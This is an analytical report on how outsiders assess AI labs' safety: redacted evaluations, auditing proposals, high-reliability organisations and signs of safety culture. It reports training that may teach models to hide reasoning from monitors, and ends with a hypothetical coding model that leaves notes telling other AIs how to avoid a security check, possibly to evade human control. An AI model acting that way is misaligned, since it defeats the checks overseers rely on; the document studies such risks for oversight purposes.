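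Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a decent safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up research would also help the least careful lab. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but METR conceded that they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

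Outside assessments of AI labs don't have to be heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But its subject was less sensitive, since a company gives away less by describing how it monitors its agents than by explaining how it trains models faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the heavy redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

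### Judgment or threshold-reading?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus changed quickly. In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, according to Zinner, it admitted that this had already happened. That week it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a filing on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

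Anthropic applied the word "expect" in its policy as it seems to have been intended, before it was sure that the evidence required it. This looks like good judgment in one respect. A benchmark score reflects research that finished months earlier, so a company that waits for the scores to prove a doubling will respond late.

But the same word was in the policy in August. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and its models were getting better at research every few months, so it had some reason to expect to pass two soon. Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was probably too high. Even so, it addressed only whether it was over the line and left its own doubt out of the public version. The August report is an example of threshold-reading because Anthropic treated a number meant to prompt concern as a limit to stay under.

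The threshold was still useful because it let outsiders and the company argue about the same quantity. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration, METR would have had no figure to recalculate or wording to contradict. The threshold was less useful for deciding what to do, because the danger doesn't change abruptly at a factor of two, and METR agreed that the risk in July was low whether or not the models had crossed it.

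Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic judged the matter in November, because it has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It also redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" plan for this stage, in which the company records all critical development work and uses AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

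### What companies do with the findings

METR's work with Anthropic is unusually well documented. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers outside evaluations more broadly. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 separate findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups had published since March 2023. They looked for a public response to the findings that mattered most for safety.

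Casper and his colleagues judged that 179 findings pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the evaluation for it. Governments and other policymakers did little better. Of the 211 findings the researchers could trace, 40 had some effect on policy, and only one led to binding action.

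The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixes a flaw, or announces the fix without saying who found it, counts as not responding. For example, testers mentioned in a forum comment that Anthropic had repaired its biological safeguards, but that repair would count only if Anthropic had published it and credited them. Companies may also have good reasons to keep quiet about security repairs. But the study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning led to anything, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on publicity to make companies act.

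### Auditors and a standards body

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* to turn such one-off arrangements into a profession. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

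The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of what outside assessors were doing when the proposal came out, and relies heavily on information from the company.
- Level 2 involves more confidential access, less trust in the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

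METR's autumn work had some features of level 2, but it covered a single risk and relied on Anthropic's records. Under the proposal, an auditor's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed, which is useful because a July assessment can be out of date by November. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a lab. Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that could supply these audits, including METR, so they have a stake in its adoption, but they also know better than most what current assessments miss.

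Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley record only partly supports this proposal. Inspections seem to have made auditors tougher, but companies and their auditors still missed about two thirds of the known weaknesses behind later restatements.

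*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested basing such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. OpenAI backed a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require labs to take in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn what they can from a competitor's model.

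A body run by the labs could hire the right people and update its tests quickly. It could also adopt its members' existing practices as the standard, much as American employers' grievance procedures came to define fair treatment. Requiring final government approval of its standards, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their supervisory body, would offer some protection if the government has people who can tell when a standard is demanding and when it merely suits the labs.

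Weak standards limit any auditor. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contain almost no commitments to look for unknown risks. An auditor could confirm that a company met every commitment in such a framework, and the company could advertise a clean result, even though nobody had looked for the failures that matter most here. The annual compliance audits in Illinois have the same limit. An honest auditor can reduce the harm by describing what the standard leaves out, but customers and legislators may read only the verdict.

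Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a related objection. She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company and a duty to fix what the testers find. The Belfer results fit her view. A duty to reply publicly to each serious finding would probably be the easiest such tool to introduce, because a company could still disagree with a finding as long as it said so.

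Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early for auditors to certify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside groups to investigate open questions first and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other labs can copy what works, scientists without a stake in the industry can form their own views, and everyone can judge how good the evaluators are.

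She seems to be right about novel alignment failures, since an auditor has no standard to apply. Her argument is weaker for safeguards that either ran or didn't, such as the contractors' missing classifiers, and labs could have those audited now. Her own remedy is also hard to carry out. In the November assessment, METR had more access than ever before and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a redacted version. That would let someone with authority over the company check the evaluators' reasoning, but independent scientists would still have to take much of it on trust.

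## Signs that a lab could handle a failure nobody listed

An auditor who has no standard for a novel alignment failure can still examine the company that would have to deal with it. Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents, even though their staff keep meeting situations the manual doesn't cover. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to work out what these organisations do differently.

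### What aircraft carriers do

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts led a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They went to sea, watched flight operations and talked to the crews. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carriers as the least stable environment the group studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency.

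An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues expected its crew to follow the rules strictly, but they were surprised by how flexible daily work was. No one can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, so small groups each look after their own part and keep telling the others what they see. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if he sees danger. Officers may criticise his judgment afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong.

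Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits:

- treating small errors as possible signs of something larger
- resisting simple explanations
- knowing what is happening at the front line now
- practising how to recover from surprises
- letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank

In one example, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony. The navy already had strict procedures for flying and for keeping the deck clear, and they worked because the seaman was honest.

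The Berkeley group studied only organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that less reliable organisations lacked the same habits. It also looked at only part of each organisation. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that a carrier also has to house and feed about six thousand people, and that flight operations may not be typical of the whole ship. An AI lab's testers could likewise have these habits while the executives who decide on releases don't.

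These habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, reports that a sonar operator and a technician in the crew had job descriptions that required them to question their commander, and neither did. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic objection in 1984, arguing that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents will eventually happen however well people run them.

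The biggest difficulty for AI labs is probably that the technology changes so fast. An aircraft carrier's crew lands familiar types of plane thousands of times, so they know what a normal landing looks like and learn within seconds whether one went wrong. A lab's staff may have worked with a new model for only a few weeks. Small deviations are hard to notice when staff don't know what is normal, and it is hard to defer to an expert on a behaviour nobody has seen before. But a lab can still let junior staff stop work, and not punish them for false alarms, while the technology is changing.

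### Measuring safety culture

If these habits matter, organisations with more of them should have fewer problems. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) found that US nuclear plants whose staff reported a better safety culture tended to perform better. Two of the researchers worked for the US nuclear regulator and the third for the industry's own safety institute.

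Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite this study, among others, as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture improves. The study is weaker evidence than they suggest, because staff may rate the culture badly after their plant has had a bad year. Well-run plants may also have newer equipment or more money, which would improve both the ratings and safety performance.

Even a real link between survey scores and safety performance may not help much in judging a single company. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both follow a normal distribution. Someone who picks the safer of two plants by survey score alone would be right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π, or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

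*Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a specialised safety culture scale that failed to distinguish between groups of staff within a plant that should have differed. Answers would probably become even less reliable if managers' bonuses or a regulator's approval depended on them. A lab could still learn something from an anonymous survey run for its own use, especially if one team's answers suddenly got worse.

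### What the published culture scores measure

Outsiders comparing the culture of AI labs have mostly had to score documents. Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies on "risk culture", and eight scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA did best, at 75%, because it promised to interview engineers about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, which has little to do with noticing strange behaviour in a model.

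The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3 and gave none an overall grade above C+. The institute's staff separately scored whistleblowing policies on 29 points.

| Company | Speak-up culture in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
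|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or below | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 25% or below | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |

xAI's row shows how much depends on what the scorer reads. Its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, which earned it 75%. The Future of Life Institute looked for a public policy that would carry out the promise and didn't find one. Anthropic's 90% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. G42, an Emirati company, also scored 90%, but SaferAI, where Stelling and her colleagues did the study, had helped write its framework.

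In its index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it can't verify what they say, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. It also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could do neither and still handle surprises well.

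### Seven signs that are harder to fake

Writing a policy takes little effort, so having one does little to distinguish a capable lab from a weak one. Suppose 90% of capable labs and 80% of weak ones have a whistleblowing policy. Learning that a lab has one multiplies the odds that it is capable by only about 1.1. Now suppose 50% of capable labs and 10% of weak ones can name a release they delayed because a junior employee raised a concern that wasn't on the checklist. Learning that a lab can name one multiplies the odds by five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why most of the signs below are things a lab has done.

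| Sign | What to look for | How a lab could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns change releases | A dated record of an unlisted concern and what changed because of it | Credit the concern for a delay that had another cause |
| Someone outside the product team can stop work | Occasions when that person did | Report only stops that cost nothing |
| Decisions record dissent | The strongest objection, and what finding would reverse the decision | Write a mild objection for the file |
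| Staff can speak up and get answers | What happened to people who reported problems, and to their reports | Publish a good policy and pay critics to leave quietly |
| The lab finds and publishes near misses | Time from event to discovery, and who discovered it | Publish only the flattering ones |
| Staff rehearse unfamiliar scenarios | Unannounced drills, and repairs made afterwards | Rehearse a script everyone has read |
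| Tests change | New tests after surprises, and reasons for dropping old ones | Add many tests that every model passes |

### Who can change a decision

OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good user ratings. An assessor with access to a lab's release files could check how often such concerns prevail by comparing the plan at the start of each review with what the lab launched, for its last ten releases. As with privacy assessments, reviews that never change anything should make the assessor suspicious. The assessor should also look for concerns that delayed a release and proved unfounded, because their absence may mean that staff speak up only when they are certain.

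The power to stop a release is often unclear or easy to override. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but company leaders can overrule it or decide without it. A board committee can then reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that person's job is to make the decision or to challenge it.

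At least one outsider has used such a power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, citing national security. A government order can stop a company that doesn't want to stop, but this one came days after the model's public release. And a government can act on an unfamiliar failure only if somebody notices the failure and reports it.

The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. That would protect the group from commercial pressure, but its members might then block useful models and face few consequences for doing so. A lab could instead let the group delay any release for two weeks, without naming a broken rule, while the board hears both sides.

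The record of a decision should show the board what the disagreement was about. Managers can still overrule a written objection, as they did before the Challenger launch, but having it in writing makes it harder for senior people to say later that they didn't know. Anthropic shares colleagues' criticism of each risk report with its board. An assessor can ask the critics whether such a record states their objections fairly. The record should also include what evidence would have changed the decision, because a team that can't name any may not have been open to changing it.

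### Whether people report problems

The US nuclear regulator uses the term "safety conscious work environment" for a workplace where staff feel free to raise concerns. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* defines it as one that encourages staff to take concerns to their managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. Formal permission to speak up may not be enough, since nurses who challenged doctors in Michigan's catheter programme also had its leaders' backing.

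The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's whistleblowing policy full marks for covering concerns specific to AI, including inadequate risk management. But it gave the policy zero on whether it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and zero on whether it promises the reporter feedback within three months. OpenAI earned full marks on both. California's SB 53 now requires monthly updates for employees who use the internal channel to report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, so staff may still get updates that a company's published policy doesn't promise.

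The policy's scope is especially important for a failure nobody listed. OpenAI told the institute that its policy covers credible safety concerns even if nobody has violated a specific rule. An employee who sees a model do something strange should be able to raise a concern without identifying a rule it broke.

Public evidence about how labs treat critics is thin and disputed. Meta obtained a ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and said the reason was sexual discrimination. Outsiders can't tell from this whether her opposition played a part. The index lists no known retaliation at Anthropic, which could mean that staff can speak safely or that unhappy staff have kept quiet. All nine companies in the index scored zero for measuring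 whether their reporting systems work. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, and AI labs could do the same.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported finding that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the written reasoning of some released models during training, to a limited extent. A model trained this way may learn to write what its trainers like and hide the rest, and OpenAI had advised against it. OpenAI fixed the training process and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Publishing this near miss gave other labs a reason to check their own training.

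The number of near misses is a poor measure, because a lab that looks harder will find more. Suppose one lab reports forty in a year and usually finds them within three days, while another reports two and took two months to find each. The second lab is probably in more danger, even though it reported fewer. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and then published its own account, so it did badly on speed and fairly well on openness.

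### Rehearsals and tests

An emergency drill can reveal that the only person who knows how to withdraw a model is on holiday, or that withdrawing it from customers leaves copies running inside the company. The Future of Life Institute asked labs whether they had held at least one full live emergency drill in the past year. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, appears to be the only company that said it had. OpenAI described emergency plans and staff on call, and pointed out that it had rolled back the GPT-4o update. Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents.

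Z.ai's answer is self-reported, and Anthropic and OpenAI may hold drills they didn't mention. The question also doesn't distinguish familiar scenarios from strange ones. To prepare a lab for an unlisted failure, someone outside the response team should invent the drill's scenario and keep it secret. The drill should leave the team unsure at first whether anything is wrong, since recognising the problem may well be the hardest part.

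Labs sometimes add tests when the old ones stop being useful. OpenAI told the institute that, in some areas, its earlier mental health tests could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. It now also uses simulated users who respond to what the model says. Anthropic built a new test after its models broke into real companies.

Looking for new kinds of risk is different from improving tests for known ones. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and said its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues did not find an equivalent commitment in the current version. OpenAI may still do the work, but outsiders no longer have a stated commitment to ask about.

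Dropping a test is harder than adding one, because nobody wants to have removed the test that would have caught the next failure. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun crew in which one man stood aside during every drill. Only a veteran of the First World War could explain to an officer that the man's job had been to hold the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organisations probably have drills like this too. A test that every model passes may still be worth keeping if it takes little effort to run and could catch a newer model getting worse. If a lab does drop a test, it should publish the last results and its reason, so that outsiders can see it wasn't hiding a failure.

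Outsiders would need access to the company to check most of these signs. Brundage and colleagues propose thorough, periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. If the auditors chose which staff to interview, the company would find it harder to put forward only its happiest employees.

### Two days before a release

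Imagine a lab that plans to release a coding model on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, an engineer reading transcripts to investigate an unrelated bug sees that in 3 of 400 tasks, the model left a note in the files explaining to the next AI that works on them how to avoid a slow security check. No test covers this behaviour, and the model has passed every test the lab requires.

At a lab that is good only at paperwork, the employee reporting the failure opens the incident form. Its categories are weapons, hacking, loss of control and "other", and it has a field for how much harm occurred. She accurately chooses "other" and "none". The system gives the report low priority and schedules a review for the following week. On Wednesday the release manager confirms that every required test is complete, and the executives sign. Nobody has lied or skipped a step, and an auditor would find the file in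 order.

A lab with the signs above also has procedures. It keeps transcripts, has a safety lead on call and lets that person delay a release. When the engineer calls him, he asks how common the notes are, not which rule they break. Three in 400 is 0.75%, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.15% to 2.2%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could leave between 1,500 and 22,000 such notes daily.

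By Tuesday afternoon, two researchers with no part in the launch have written down two explanations for the model's notes. The model may be imitating programmers, who often leave tips for colleagues, or it may be helping other AIs avoid human control. If it is imitating programmers, it should leave notes about as often when it expects a person to read them, but if it is helping other AIs avoid control, it should leave fewer.

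Overnight they run 2,000 new tasks and tell the model in half of them that a person will read every file. The model leaves notes in 4 of those 1,000 tasks and in 9 of the other 1,000. That is the pattern they feared, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. To be reasonably sure, they need around 20,000 tasks, which they can't finish before Thursday.

The safety lead decides on Wednesday that the lab can release the model for ordinary chat, where it can't edit files, but must hold back the coding agent for a week. The product manager objects that the notes have hurt nobody and that a competitor will launch on Friday. The safety lead records her objection in words she accepts. He also writes down what would change his mind. If the larger run shows no meaningful difference, the lab will release the agent with a filter that removes the notes. He sends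 the record to the board and tells the engineer his decision.

The larger run may well show that the model was only imitating programmers. The lab would then have lost a week of sales to a false alarm, and the product manager would have been right about the risk. Whether the delay was a good decision depends on how often such alarms are real. Suppose a week's delay costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the alarm is real. The delay is worth it if more than one alarm in fifty is real. A lab can't estimate that rate unless it records its false alarms, and it won't have many to record if engineers learn that raising one hurts their careers.
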